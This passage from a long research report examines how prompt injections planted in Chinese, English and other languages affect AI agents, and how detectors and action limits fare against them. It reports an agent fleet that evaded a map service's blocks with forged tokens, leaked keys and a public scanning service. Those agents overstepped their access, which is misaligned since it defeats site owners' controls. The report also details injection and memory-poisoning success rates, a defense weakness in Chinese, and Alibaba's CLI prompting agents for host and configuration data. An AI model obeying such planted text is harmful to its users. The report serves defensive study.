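| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, planted instructions worked far better in English than in any other language. On Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Russian worked better than English and Vietnamese worked equally well. An attacker who knew only that English had worked best on one model could therefore choose the wrong language for another. These models also had no tools and only gave ratings.

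### Foreign text aimed at agents with tools

Google DeepMind tested Chinese planted text on Gemini, a model that can call tools. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations in which Gemini has access to a private detail about the user, such as a passport number, and then retrieves an email containing planted text. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a tool call that sends this detail to the attacker.

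An automated search had produced English texts that worked against Gemini 2.0 without added defenses. Shi and colleagues translated these texts into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, while the rest of the conversation presumably stayed in English. Translation weakened 74% of the texts, especially the most successful ones. Some texts that had done badly in English worked better in translation, with the largest improvement in Chinese.

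This comparison favors English. The search tried many wordings and kept those that worked best in English, and translation preserves their meaning but not the exact wording that made them effective. The texts that ranked highest in English probably also owed some of their success to luck, and those that ranked lowest had little room to get worse. To compare the languages fairly, Google would have to run the search in Chinese from the start. Shi and colleagues call their test a baseline rather than a systematic study.

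Shi and colleagues also expect one of Google's defenses to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, though they don't test this. The defense inserts a special marker into the email every eight characters. This breaks up English words, so the model is less likely to read them as a command. But eight Chinese characters can hold a whole sentence, so more of a Chinese instruction would stay intact. If Shi and colleagues are right, attackers would have a reason to switch to Chinese when an operator has tuned the defense on English attacks.

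*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested planted text in English, Kurdish, Arabic and an English-Kurdish mix, but not in Chinese. The tasks and environments came from AgentDojo, one of the English benchmarks used in the joint exercise. The AgentShield system raises an alarm when an agent touches one of its traps. It adds fake tools that no legitimate task needs, plants fake passwords, and checks values such as bank account numbers against an approved list.

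| Share of attacks that set off the alarm | English | Kurdish | Arabic | English and Kurdish mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 34.4% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.2% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 24.3% | 25.8% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6% | 24.7% | 25.8% | 26.2% |

These are detection rates, which can differ a great deal from attack success rates. The traps would miss an agent that obeyed the grey line and ordered from the Ningbo factory if that factory were already on the manager's list of approved suppliers. They would also flag an agent that called a fake tool but never did what the attacker wanted. The lower rate for Kurdish on GPT-4o-mini could mean that fewer agents followed the Kurdish text or that the traps missed more of those that did.

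Attack success rates by language would settle this, but Rassul and Rashid report them only by model. Without added defenses, attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 7.2% on DeepSeek-V3, 1.8% on Llama 3.3 and never on GPT-5-mini. But elsewhere they count 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, all of which AgentShield detected. They must be using "successful" in two senses, and the second probably means something closer to the agent doing something suspicious.

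The size of the language gap is also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's rates in English and Kurdish differ by 10.9 points, but the paper reports a gap of 6.4, perhaps from a separate set of repeated runs. For GPT-5-mini, the rates differ by 3.1 points, but the paper reports 5.2. If each language had 128 runs, the standard error of the 10.9-point difference would be about 6 points. For the other two models, the English and Kurdish rates differ by at most 2.3 points.

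### English text in foreign documents

The attacks so far target the agent's current task. Some assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, so planted text can also affect later tasks. Suppose the grey line gets the manager's agent to record that the company always buys from this factory. A year later, the manager asks for suppliers of steel lunchboxes. The agent consults its notes and favors the factory, even though nobody has reopened the factory's page.

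Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested how often planted text creates such a false note. Their main experiment, all in English, compared a simple attack with a stronger one refined by automated search. When the assistant managed its own notes, the stronger attack planted false preferences and beliefs in 64.2% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% on GPT-5.5, with four other models in between. Notes meant to change what an agent does later were planted in 6.5% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% to 97% on the other models.

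An appendix covers documents in 20 languages other than English, with the planted text still in English. Across 200 samples, the stronger attack's success rate ranged from 66% to 99.5% among the six models tested. That is almost the same as the all-English range for preferences and beliefs. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different documents, but there is no sign that having the rest of the document in another language gave the models much protection.

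For the manager, this is the most relevant result in the section. If the users' requests were in English, as seems likely, the test approximates A(E,Z,E), the case in which the factory puts an English line on its Chinese page. The models mostly seem to have followed the English line, even though it should look out of place among foreign text and a careful model could treat it as a warning sign. The result combines 20 languages, so the rate for Chinese documents could be higher or lower.

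It also measures only whether the assistant wrote the note. Harm requires two more steps:

P(harm) = P(note written) × P(note retrieved later) × P(agent acts on it)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later steps in new conversations, without the original document. When an agent's new task was related to the note, the memory system retrieved it 94–98% of the time, and agents that received it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. For unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate fell to 13–18%, and the attacker's success rate among agents that received the note fell to 6–17%. The language of the original document should matter little by this stage, because only the note remains.

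### Which languages attackers choose

Planted text in a foreign language was one of the least successful strategies in a large public competition to mislead AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The organizers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, including "Multilingual Text", which covers planted text that is partly or wholly in a language other than English. This strategy succeeded in 1.9% of 1,550 attempts, or about 29 times. Only appeals to emotion did worse. The most successful strategy, imitating the agent's own reasoning, succeeded in 4.3% of attempts.

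The scenarios appear to have been in English. The multilingual category covers any language or mixture of languages, and the published example is in Japanese. There is no separate figure for Chinese.

The 1.9% success rate for multilingual attempts doesn't isolate the effect of language, because participants chose their own targets and methods. Success rates varied by model, from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants may have tried other languages mainly when English had failed on a difficult model. Even if other languages worked exactly as well as English on every model, the multilingual rate would be 1.9% with 70% of attempts on models with a 1% success rate and 30% on models with a 4% success rate.

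The type of task matters in the same way, since attacks on agents with ordinary tools succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on coding agents. Skill matters too, because the 50 most active participants account for about 88% of all activity, and a category this small could reflect the habits of a few people. Attempts have about four strategy labels on average, so a Japanese text that appealed to emotion would count in both of the weakest categories.

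The definition of success may put foreign-language attacks at a further disadvantage. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer. If an agent obeyed a Japanese instruction and then mentioned the odd Japanese text to its user, the attack would count as a failure, even though the agent had done the same harm. A controlled test would give the same models the same planted text in each language, in the same scenarios.

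The survey of live websites can't show which languages attackers prefer either. Khodayari and colleagues didn't set out to study language, and although the ten most widespread templates they found are all in English, they searched only for English phrases. They did find about 1,500 instructions meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, which is roughly what the factory is trying to do.

### Resistance or poor comprehension

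An attack success rate can't separate resistance from poor comprehension, because it is roughly the product of two probabilities:

A = P(understands the text) × P(obeys, once it understands)

Suppose a model understands all planted instructions in English and obeys 30% of them, but obeys only 18% of those in Chinese. It may understand 60% of the Chinese instructions and obey 30% of the ones it understands, or it may understand all of them and obey 18%. If a new version of the model read Chinese perfectly, the rate for Chinese would rise to 30% in the first case and stay at 18% in the second.

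Vo and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether a model understands the language of the planted text. Besides instructions, they planted copies of the search query in the passages, in the same eight languages. A planted query contains nothing to obey, and it can mislead a model only if the model recognizes what it means. GPT-OSS-20B rated 22% of passages too highly with no planted text, 27% with the query planted in English and 30% with it planted in Thai, so it evidently understood some Thai. But the Thai instruction had no effect, while the English one raised the figure to 69%.

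Poor comprehension therefore doesn't fully explain why this model ignored Thai instructions, although an instruction may be harder to understand than a few search terms. The model also hadn't learned to resist planted commands, since it readily followed English ones. Its training may have taught it to follow mainly English commands. Such protection is also fragile, because improving the model for Thai users will probably make it more likely to follow planted Thai instructions.

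The Kurdish results fit the comprehension explanation better. Rassul and Rashid point out that one of OpenAI's older tokenizers splits Kurdish text into 3.87 times as many pieces as English, and a newer one into 2.33 times as many. Heavy splitting tends to make a language harder for a model to process. They argue that the gap between English and Kurdish shrinks as models become more capable. Four models are weak evidence for a trend, and these results are alarm rates, but the Canadian team in the joint exercise expected the same trend for Farsi.

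Explicit refusals are the clearest sign of resistance, because a model can't warn its user about an instruction it hasn't understood. In the all-English experiments on memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often explicitly refused to store the false note, whereas the other models more often ignored the failed attack without comment. A model that says nothing may have resisted the instruction or may not have understood it. To find out which, an experimenter could ask the model afterwards to translate the planted text, or could put a harmless request in the same place and language, since a model that follows the harmless request and declines the harmful one has understood both.

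More capable models will understand more Chinese, but they won't necessarily be better at resisting instructions planted in it. Shi and colleagues tested successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 and found that general ability improved dramatically while resistance to planted instructions did not. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. In the competition, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models were harder to mislead, but the organizers conclude that, across all the models, resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its ability.

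Deliberate training helps models resist attacks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks, and it resisted them better than earlier versions did. But Google's attacks were mostly in English. If the resistance carries over only partly to other languages, a model with excellent Chinese could still be easier to mislead in Chinese than in English. That would fit Model A's results in the joint exercise.

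The factory can choose the language of its grey line, so the manager's actual risk is the larger of A(E,Z,Z) and A(E,Z,E). Poor comprehension of Chinese can lower only A(E,Z,Z).

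## Detecting planted instructions in Chinese and English

An attacker can plant instructions in Chinese or English, so a defense that works only in English leaves users exposed. The most direct evidence on whether detection carries over from one language to the other comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers made a Chinese version of AgentDojo, the standard test of whether agents resist planted instructions. They then checked whether the internal activity of the model Qwen3-8B reveals that it has just read a planted instruction.

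### A probe trained in one language and tested in the other

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and z the score. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, so that z is high when there is a planted instruction and low when there isn't.

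Dong and colleagues took the activations from just before each of the agent's turns. They counted a turn as positive if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They trained the probe on eight combinations of environment, system prompt and attack template, and tested it on 16 combinations in which the environment, prompt and template were all new.

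The results are reported as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Most of the probe's ability to detect planted instructions transfers between English and Chinese. On Chinese runs, the English-trained probe ranks a negative case above a positive one 6.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the Chinese-trained probe. On English runs, the error rate is 4.7% for the Chinese-trained probe and 2.5% for the English-trained probe. Training on both languages removes nearly all of this loss, but the joint probe also had about twice as much training data and used a different layer, which may partly explain its better performance.

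A linear probe uses only one fixed direction in activation space. If a direction learned from English also works on Chinese, the model must represent something about these tool results in much the same way in both languages.

The probe may be detecting directives in general rather than attacks. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues had the model choose between paired statements about what it had read. For Qwen3-8B, the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond best matched the probe's behavior, better than the statement that there was a risk of prompt injection. An honest product page may also contain directives, such as a request to contact the sales office before ordering, so a probe like this might raise a false alarm there.

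The probe may also be partly detecting a familiar format. Two of the four "new" attack templates repeat most of the wording of a training template, and the Chinese version preserves the structure of the planted texts. But familiar wording can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-8B probes trained on AgentDojo also reached 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks.

### What one 8-billion-parameter model can't show

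Dong and colleagues tested eight models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters in English, and the best probe for each scored between 0.934 and 0.979. They tested only one model in Chinese, Qwen3-8B, which comes from a Chinese company. A model trained on less Chinese might represent the two languages less similarly.

The single-language scores come from layer 25 of 36, which the researchers chose because it gave the best average transfer on the test data. This makes the scores slightly optimistic. English-trained probes transferred less reliably from some of the middle layers, and an operator with only English examples of attacks wouldn't know which layer to use for Chinese.

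The Chinese version also translates both the user's text and the tool content, so the study compares all-English runs with all-Chinese ones. It doesn't test an English request with a Chinese page, though a signal that is similar in both languages would probably appear there too.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. If every Chinese page scored lower than its English equivalent by the same amount, the AUROC within each language would be unchanged, but an alarm threshold set on English pages would miss more attacks on Chinese ones.

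Detecting an instruction is also different from resisting it. In the study's hardest English settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time, even though the probe works well on this model. Dong and colleagues then added a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe score was high. The attack success rate fell to 2.9%, while success on tasks without attacks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. The same method reduced the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B from 44.0% to 7.0%.

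Operators can't read a closed model's activations. But the Qwen3-8B probe did about as well on transcripts of other models' runs as those models' own probes, so an operator could run Qwen3-8B, a small model, alongside a closed one as a detector.

### Detectors that read only the text

Other detectors look only at the text. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, May 2026) tests one on English and Bangla. The detector combines a small Qwen model, trained to spot planted instructions, with a classifier based on short sequences of characters. The researchers inserted attacks into emails, tables, articles and code, and used machine translation to produce the Bangla versions.

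The best version scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Even a detector that flagged every text would score 0.83, because the published scores imply that about 71% of the test texts contained attacks. They also imply that the best version missed 10.9% of attacks and flagged about 11% of clean texts. At those rates, if one web page in 1,000 contained a planted instruction, the detector would raise about 114 false alarms per 1,000 pages and probably catch the one real attack.

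The detector's F1 score differed by about five points between the two languages. Muhtadi and Tazwar also tested whether the detector protected seven language models. When the detector flagged a text, the system added a security notice to the model's instructions.

| Average attack success rate | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.1% | 21.2% |
| Bangla | 26.0% | 20.2% |

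The detector reduced attack success more in English than in Bangla. The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-9B, where attack success fell from 41.1% to 10.7% in English but only from 45.0% to 32.7% in Bangla. Across both languages, the share of attacks in which this model both resisted the attack and completed the user's task fell from 19% to 2%, so even the English gain may have come largely from the model failing to complete tasks.

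Bangla results are weak evidence about Chinese, which is far more common in training data. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, April 2026) covers Chinese, English, Russian and Arabic, but it tests harmful user prompts rather than text planted in content.

The method needs no attack examples in Chinese. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this list with the lists in a "codebook" of 13,811 harmful English prompts and blocks the new prompt if its list is close enough to any of them. The table shows the share of harmful prompts caught when the system may flag at most 1% of harmless ones. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages.

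| Test set | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.8% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 87.7% | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 6.4% |

The type of attack affects detection much more than the language does. The system catches most of the Safe-Guard prompts, which tend to follow standard templates, but misses about 95% of the more varied Aegis prompts in every language. The gap between English and Chinese is small with this embedding model, but with a different one, the catch rate on the first test set was 24.4% in English and 7.9% in Chinese.

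The right similarity cutoff can also differ by language. On the first test set, the cutoff that kept false alarms near 1% was 0.79 for English and 0.75 for Chinese, presumably because Chinese prompts are rarely as similar to an English example as English prompts are. Using the English cutoff for both languages would miss more Chinese attacks.

Alanova and colleagues also report that the codebook prevented an average of 96% of successful attacks on the first test set. Their counts imply that it blocked about 494 of 500 harmful Chinese prompts in that set, but it caught only about 22% at the 1% limit. The system must have used a much looser cutoff to block that many, which would also block many harmless prompts.

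### Which commercial filters cover Chinese

An operator is more likely to use a ready-made filter than to train a probe. Meta tested its free filter, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, but not Chinese. Meta also trained it on non-English attacks, but doesn't name the languages. Meta recommends a smaller version, with 22 million parameters, to developers with limited computing power who handle only English.

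*Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the two tiers of a filter sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS warns that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. Microsoft's filter checks both prompts and documents. Microsoft's 2024 guide, *Prompt Shields*, lists eight languages for the filter, including Chinese. Microsoft now lists the same eight for its content safety models in general.

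| Filter | Coverage of Chinese |
|---|---|
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Not among the tested languages; training languages not named |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Not among the tested languages; base model not multilingual |
| AWS, Standard tier | Simplified: tuned and tested; Traditional: tested only |
| AWS, Classic tier | Not supported |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | Trained and tested |

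A Ningbo factory's page would normally be in Simplified Chinese, so the AWS product could protect the manager on one tier but do little on the other.

An operator can't tell from a list of supported languages how well a filter works in each one. AWS gives no error rates with its language table. Meta's larger filter has an AUROC of 0.998 in English and 0.995 in its multilingual test, while the smaller one drops from 0.995 to 0.942. Meta reports catch rates at a 1% false-alarm rate only for English (97.5% for the larger filter and 88.7% for the smaller one). The codebook results show how much a system's usefulness can depend on its catch rate at a given false-alarm rate.

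### Translating pages before checking them

If a filter works best in English, an operator could translate the factory's page into English and check the translation, even if the filter had little or no training in Chinese. Alanova and colleagues cite work by Bell and colleagues, who found that translating a text and then classifying it detected toxic language better than a multilingual classifier did. The advantage was largest for languages with little training data, so it may be smaller for Chinese.

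Alanova and colleagues also warn that translation can change a prompt's meaning. In their tests, the codebook detected 87.7% of the Safe-Guard prompts that Google Translate had translated from English into Chinese, but 80.1% of those translated by another system, M2M100. Errors in translating Chinese into English could also affect a filter.

The *MAPS* test offers some indirect support, since translating Chinese tasks into English made attacks on GPT-5-mini less successful. But the translated text was the user's request, which is already in English in the manager's case, and the test didn't involve a filter.

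The effect on legitimate Chinese pages depends on which version the agent reads. If it reads only the translation, translation errors can affect its work, and translating the Chinese shop in *X-WebAgentBench* made GPT-4o perform worse. An operator can avoid this by checking the translation but giving the agent the original page. The minimum order then still reads 1万件, and the main drawbacks are added time and false alarms. If the operator checks both versions and each check wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, the two together will wrongly flag up to 2%.

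A language model used for translation is also exposed to any planted instructions, so the operator should give it no tools and no access to private data.

### Blocking unexpected languages

Blocking Chinese text is simpler and takes fewer resources. An agent that reviews English conference papers has little need for Chinese sentences, so a filter could have removed the hidden Chinese line in Theocharopoulos and colleagues' test. The filter would not have removed the English line, which did at least as much harm.

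As a rough guide, blocking every attempt in the public competition that used a language other than English would have prevented only about 0.3% of the successful attacks. The figure could be higher where attackers use other languages more often.

For the manager's agent, Chinese isn't unexpected, and an agent that can't read any Chinese pages can't do the job, however safe it is.

A narrower rule could remove English sentences from Chinese pages. This would address a weakness that Pulipaka and colleagues found: assistants often stored false notes after reading English instructions in foreign documents. But Chinese suppliers use English for brand names, safety standards and messages to overseas buyers, so the rule would delete some information the manager needs. It would also miss instructions planted in Chinese.

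An operator could instead treat an unexpected language as a reason to check a page more closely. An honest supplier's page would then take longer to process but would still reach the agent.

### Limiting what the agent may do

An operator can also leave the text alone and restrict the agent's actions. The manager's agent could search, read pages and draft a request for a quote on its own, but would need approval to place an order or send private data. This check applies to the tool call, so it works the same way whether the grey line was in Chinese or English.

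As an invented example, suppose the agent obeys 30% of Chinese grey lines and 40% of English ones, and the manager mistakenly approves 5% of the unwanted orders. The factory then gets an order in 1.5% of the Chinese cases and 2% of the English ones, so the difference between the languages shrinks from ten percentage points to half a point. If the agent cannot place orders, both rates are zero. The manager's approval gives no protection if the manager approves everything without reading it.

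This approach has little effect on Chinese pages without planted instructions, because the agent can still read them in full. It causes problems when the agent has a legitimate reason to change its next step because of something on a page. For example, a factory might accept quote requests only through a form on another company's site, and a rule that allows only known sites would block the request.

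Dong and colleagues describe several systems of this kind but give no success rates. One checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task, another holds the agent to a planned sequence of tool calls, and a third tracks where information came from and gives different parts of the system separate permissions.

Language can still matter if a model makes these judgments. To decide whether submitting a Chinese form serves an English request, the model has to understand both. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients doesn't require understanding either language. English and Kurdish attacks triggered AgentShield's fixed traps at similar rates on three of the four models tested, though these traps detect attacks rather than prevent them.

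Restricting an agent's actions won't correct its false conclusions. An agent that can't place orders can still wrongly tell the manager that the bottles passed their food-contact test, and the manager may then order them.

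## Two incidents in which English text was aimed at agents on Chinese services

In late 2026, outsiders addressed text to agents running on Tencent's cloud, and Alibaba's cloud service sent instructions to an agent that was using it. Both incidents reverse the languages of the office manager's case, since the agents' tasks were probably in Chinese, while the text aimed at them was in English at Alibaba and may have been in English at Tencent. They bear on the narrower question of whether, outside a laboratory, text in one language can influence an agent whose task is in another, but they don't show how an agent instructed in English handles a Chinese page.

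### Thousands of attempts to learn which gate people use

*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a large group of agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between September 28 and October 8. A typical task was to find out which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most Amap users navigate to. According to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026), one agent found that 71% use the north gate, 23% the east gate and 6% the southeast gate.

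Amap blocks most automated visitors, so the agents used the browser of urlquery.net, a public service that opens suspicious links and publishes a record of what happens. The agents packed small programs into web addresses and submitted them to the service, whose browser ran the programs. The researchers could watch this activity because the records are public.

TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* lists further workarounds. The agents tried to forge Amap's security tokens, sent 57 requests to Alibaba's test servers, and used map keys that other people had left exposed on the web. They also sent requests through Baidu Translate, apparently to get around the block. Most attempts failed, but one of the exposed keys returned real data.

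### A message that only agents would see

The researchers published a preliminary report on October 4, while the agents were still running. They then noticed that a message in one of the agents' drop boxes contained the word "fleet", the researchers' term for the group, which suggested that some agents had read the report.

In response, the researchers added text to the report that was hidden from human readers. It advertised a service that would take agents' requests for web data and forward them to an agent that could operate a computer. In reality, the researchers ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, the text also falsely suggested that the service had already helped other agents. The hidden text was an indirect prompt injection, although its purpose was to investigate.

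Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, set up the inbox and found about ten messages there the next day, according to a New York Times article that Infobae published in Spanish. The hidden text advertised the inbox, so a message there is good evidence that the sender had read the text and acted on it. The timing and content of the messages suggest that they came from agents rather than a human prankster who had found the text in the page's code. They arrived over about a day and stopped on October 8, when the fleet's other activity did, and the senders' accounts of the services they had tried matched what the researchers had observed.

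### Which languages were involved

The replies that the researchers and the New York Times quote at length were in Chinese. But the researchers also wrote in Chinese in the exchange they published, and an agent may answer a Chinese message in Chinese to match the sender. The replies are therefore weaker evidence about the agents' working language than they seem.

The reply to Dylan Freedman, a New York Times reporter, could be more informative about the language of the agent's task. Freedman asked the agents who they were and what they wanted the world to know, and the researchers passed the questions on. About an hour later, an answer addressed to Freedman arrived in Chinese. If the researchers passed on the questions in English, the agent switched to Chinese on its own, which would suggest that its task was in Chinese. But the researchers may well have translated the questions first.

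Nearly all the tasks concerned parks, museums, zoos and hospitals in China, which also suggests that the instructions were in Chinese. In at least one exception, some runs on September 30 dealt with a dashboard of cancer statistics from British Columbia.

The language of the hidden text is the least certain of all. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* quotes some of its questions in English, including "Who is your operator?", and the preliminary report that contained it also seems to have been in English. But NDTV may have quoted a translation, because another of those questions, asking which model the agent was, appears in Chinese in the researchers' inbox messages.

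What the incident can show depends on the languages of the tasks and the hidden text. If the tasks were in Chinese and the hidden text was in English, this was a case of A(Z,E,E), the combination that *MAPS* probably tested, and English text led agents to do something their Chinese tasks hadn't asked for. If the hidden text was also in Chinese, there was no language mismatch between it and the tasks.

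Even if the languages were confirmed, nobody could calculate an attack success rate, because the number of agents that read the hidden text is unknown. At most about ten different agents wrote on the first day. If ten did, the rate would be 50% if 20 agents had read the text, but only 1% if 1,000 had.

The size of the fleet doesn't help much. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that four to eight runs were usually active at once on the fleet's busiest day, with a peak of 14, but that a handful of fast agents could have produced the same pattern. And an agent that read the invitation and ignored it would have left nothing in the inbox.

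### What the agents accepted and what one refused

In the exchange that Eicher and colleagues published, they asked an agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents. The agent answered seven minutes later without naming its model. It said it was an automated research agent checking a public fact, the number of entrance labels that Amap shows for a tourist site.

The researchers then sent the agent the map data it wanted and asked for details of its computer system, such as a list of running programs, with any passwords or keys removed. The agent thanked them and wrote that their data agreed with what it had found through a separate channel. It said it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) with no direct internet connection. It declined to give details of its processes, routing or network configuration, for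 security reasons.

The agent accepted strangers' offer of help and told them what it was working on, but withheld the technical details that might have been most useful to an attacker. Other agents seem to have behaved similarly. According to Xataka's *Han pillado a una flota de agentes de IA rebeldes*, the agents generally refused to describe their environment, and some denied being part of a fleet.

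Accepting the offer is different from obeying the factory's grey line, because the inbox gave the Tencent agents a way to finish their task. One of them told the researchers that Amap had blocked its sandbox, so it couldn't fetch the data itself. Such an agent has a reason to use the service even if it treats the text as information rather than a command. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether these agents would have followed an instruction that went against their task.

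It also doesn't show how far the agents would have believed false data. The agent said it had checked the researchers' answer against another source, and the two agreed. If they had disagreed, its choice between them would have shown much more about how it weighed information from strangers.

Even the sandbox disclosure may have revealed less than it appears to. The preliminary report had already published the name of a proxy, "hysandbox-ats", that carried the agents' traffic. An agent that had read the report could have copied the name from it without revealing anything new about its own surroundings.

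### Which models were running

On October 16, Tencent's AI unit, Hunyuan, said the company had been using the agents to evaluate third-party models and that the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that Tencent's review found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent also said it was tightening its network controls and its monitoring of agents. Alibaba declined to comment.

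Tencent didn't say whose models the agents used, and the researchers could not identify the models. Some agents gave their model as Claude, and 211 of the 1,810 scans on the busiest day were labeled "claude". But the agents' code was closer in style to that of Hunyuan and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

A model's own account of its identity is poor evidence of what it is. When the researchers asked Tencent's Hy3 model what it was, it said it was Claude in 29 of 36 attempts. They think Tencent probably gave the agents the kind of instructions used in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. It is also possible, but less likely, that the models learned the name from training on text that Claude wrote.

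The proxy's name suggests Hunyuan, often shortened to HY, but a proxy's operator can choose any name, and this one describes the test environment, not necessarily the model inside. GLM would fit both the code comparison and Tencent's statement, but no one has confirmed it.

This uncertainty limits what we can learn about language from this case. Planted text in the same language can work well on one model and badly on another, as Vo and colleagues found with Russian. Without knowing the model, we can't tell whether the manager's agent would have responded to the same text.

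### English text from Alibaba Cloud's own tool

The language of the planted text is certain in the second incident. On December 1, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro reported on V2EX, a Chinese forum, that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions meant for an AI agent. Developers type commands into such a tool to manage servers and databases, and their agents can too.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that many of the developer's requests began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Instead of the usual answer, some returned 7,153 bytes of English text, purportedly from an "analysis proxy" that needed information about the client.

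The text included requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address attached to the developer's code. Other requests covered the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools. The agent needed none of this to do what the developer had asked. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入* adds that one request was specifically for Claude Code's model settings.

The developer wrote in Chinese on a Chinese forum, so the agent's task was probably in Chinese, but neither account gives the task's language. English text would also look less out of place here than on a Ningbo factory's page, because software tools return a lot of English whatever language their users speak. A filter that blocked unexpected languages would probably have let this text through.

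The developer checked where the text came from. A separate program received the same response over a connection with a valid Alibaba certificate, and the text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifying string of the official tool. Changing just the version number in that string made the text disappear. This evidence suggests that the text came from Alibaba's own systems and not from a tampered copy of the tool, but all of it was gathered on one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behavior.

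Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that its systems had sent the text. In a statement on the social network Weibo, it said that a high rate of calls through an agent had triggered a security measure against suspected automated abuse. The measure blocked the requests and prompted for details of the task's environment, which the company said it would use only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

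The explanation doesn't account for the developer also receiving the text after a single request. Earlier heavy use may have marked the account or computer as suspicious, but that is a guess. As of December 4, it was unclear whether the company had completed the change.

No agent is known to have complied. The developer didn't supply the information or contact the address in the text, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received data from anyone else. The accounts don't establish whether the agent declined on its own or the developer noticed the text and stepped in, so the outcome isn't evidence that the agent resisted.

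### What incidents and experiments can each establish

The Alibaba case shows that a major company has put instructions for agents into its tool results, which an experiment can't show. In most of the tests described earlier, the attacker is an outsider who has altered a page or an email. Here the text came from the service the developer was using, through its official tool and with a valid certificate. An agent that trusted only official sources would still have been exposed to it.

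The Tencent case likewise shows that agents working on someone else's task will sometimes write to strangers who offer help. Nobody had planned the encounter, and the agents found the report without the researchers sending them to it. In an experiment, the researcher usually makes sure the agent meets the planted text, and so can't learn how often the agent would find such text on its own.

Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often an attack works, because the way they are discovered affects which cases get counted. The inbox recorded only agents that responded to the hidden text. The forum post came from a user who had noticed the Alibaba text, but if an agent had sent the data without saying so, its user might not have known there was anything to report. Counting known cases would therefore overstate compliance in the first incident and could understate it in the second.

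There are also very few known cases. Even if the developer's agent did refuse by itself, a single refusal is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an attack success rate as high as 95%. If 300 independent runs produced no successful attacks, the upper limit would be about 1%.

Only an experiment can isolate the effect of language. For the Tencent case, researchers could post the same invitation on a page in English or Chinese, chosen at random, and give agents tasks in both languages. They would have to log every visit to the page to count the agents that ignored the invitation. The Alibaba text would be easier to test, because researchers could return it in either language in place of a normal tool result, on a computer with invented login names and addresses. The share of agents that sent those details would be the attack success rate for each combination of languages, including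 the manager's English task with a Chinese instruction.
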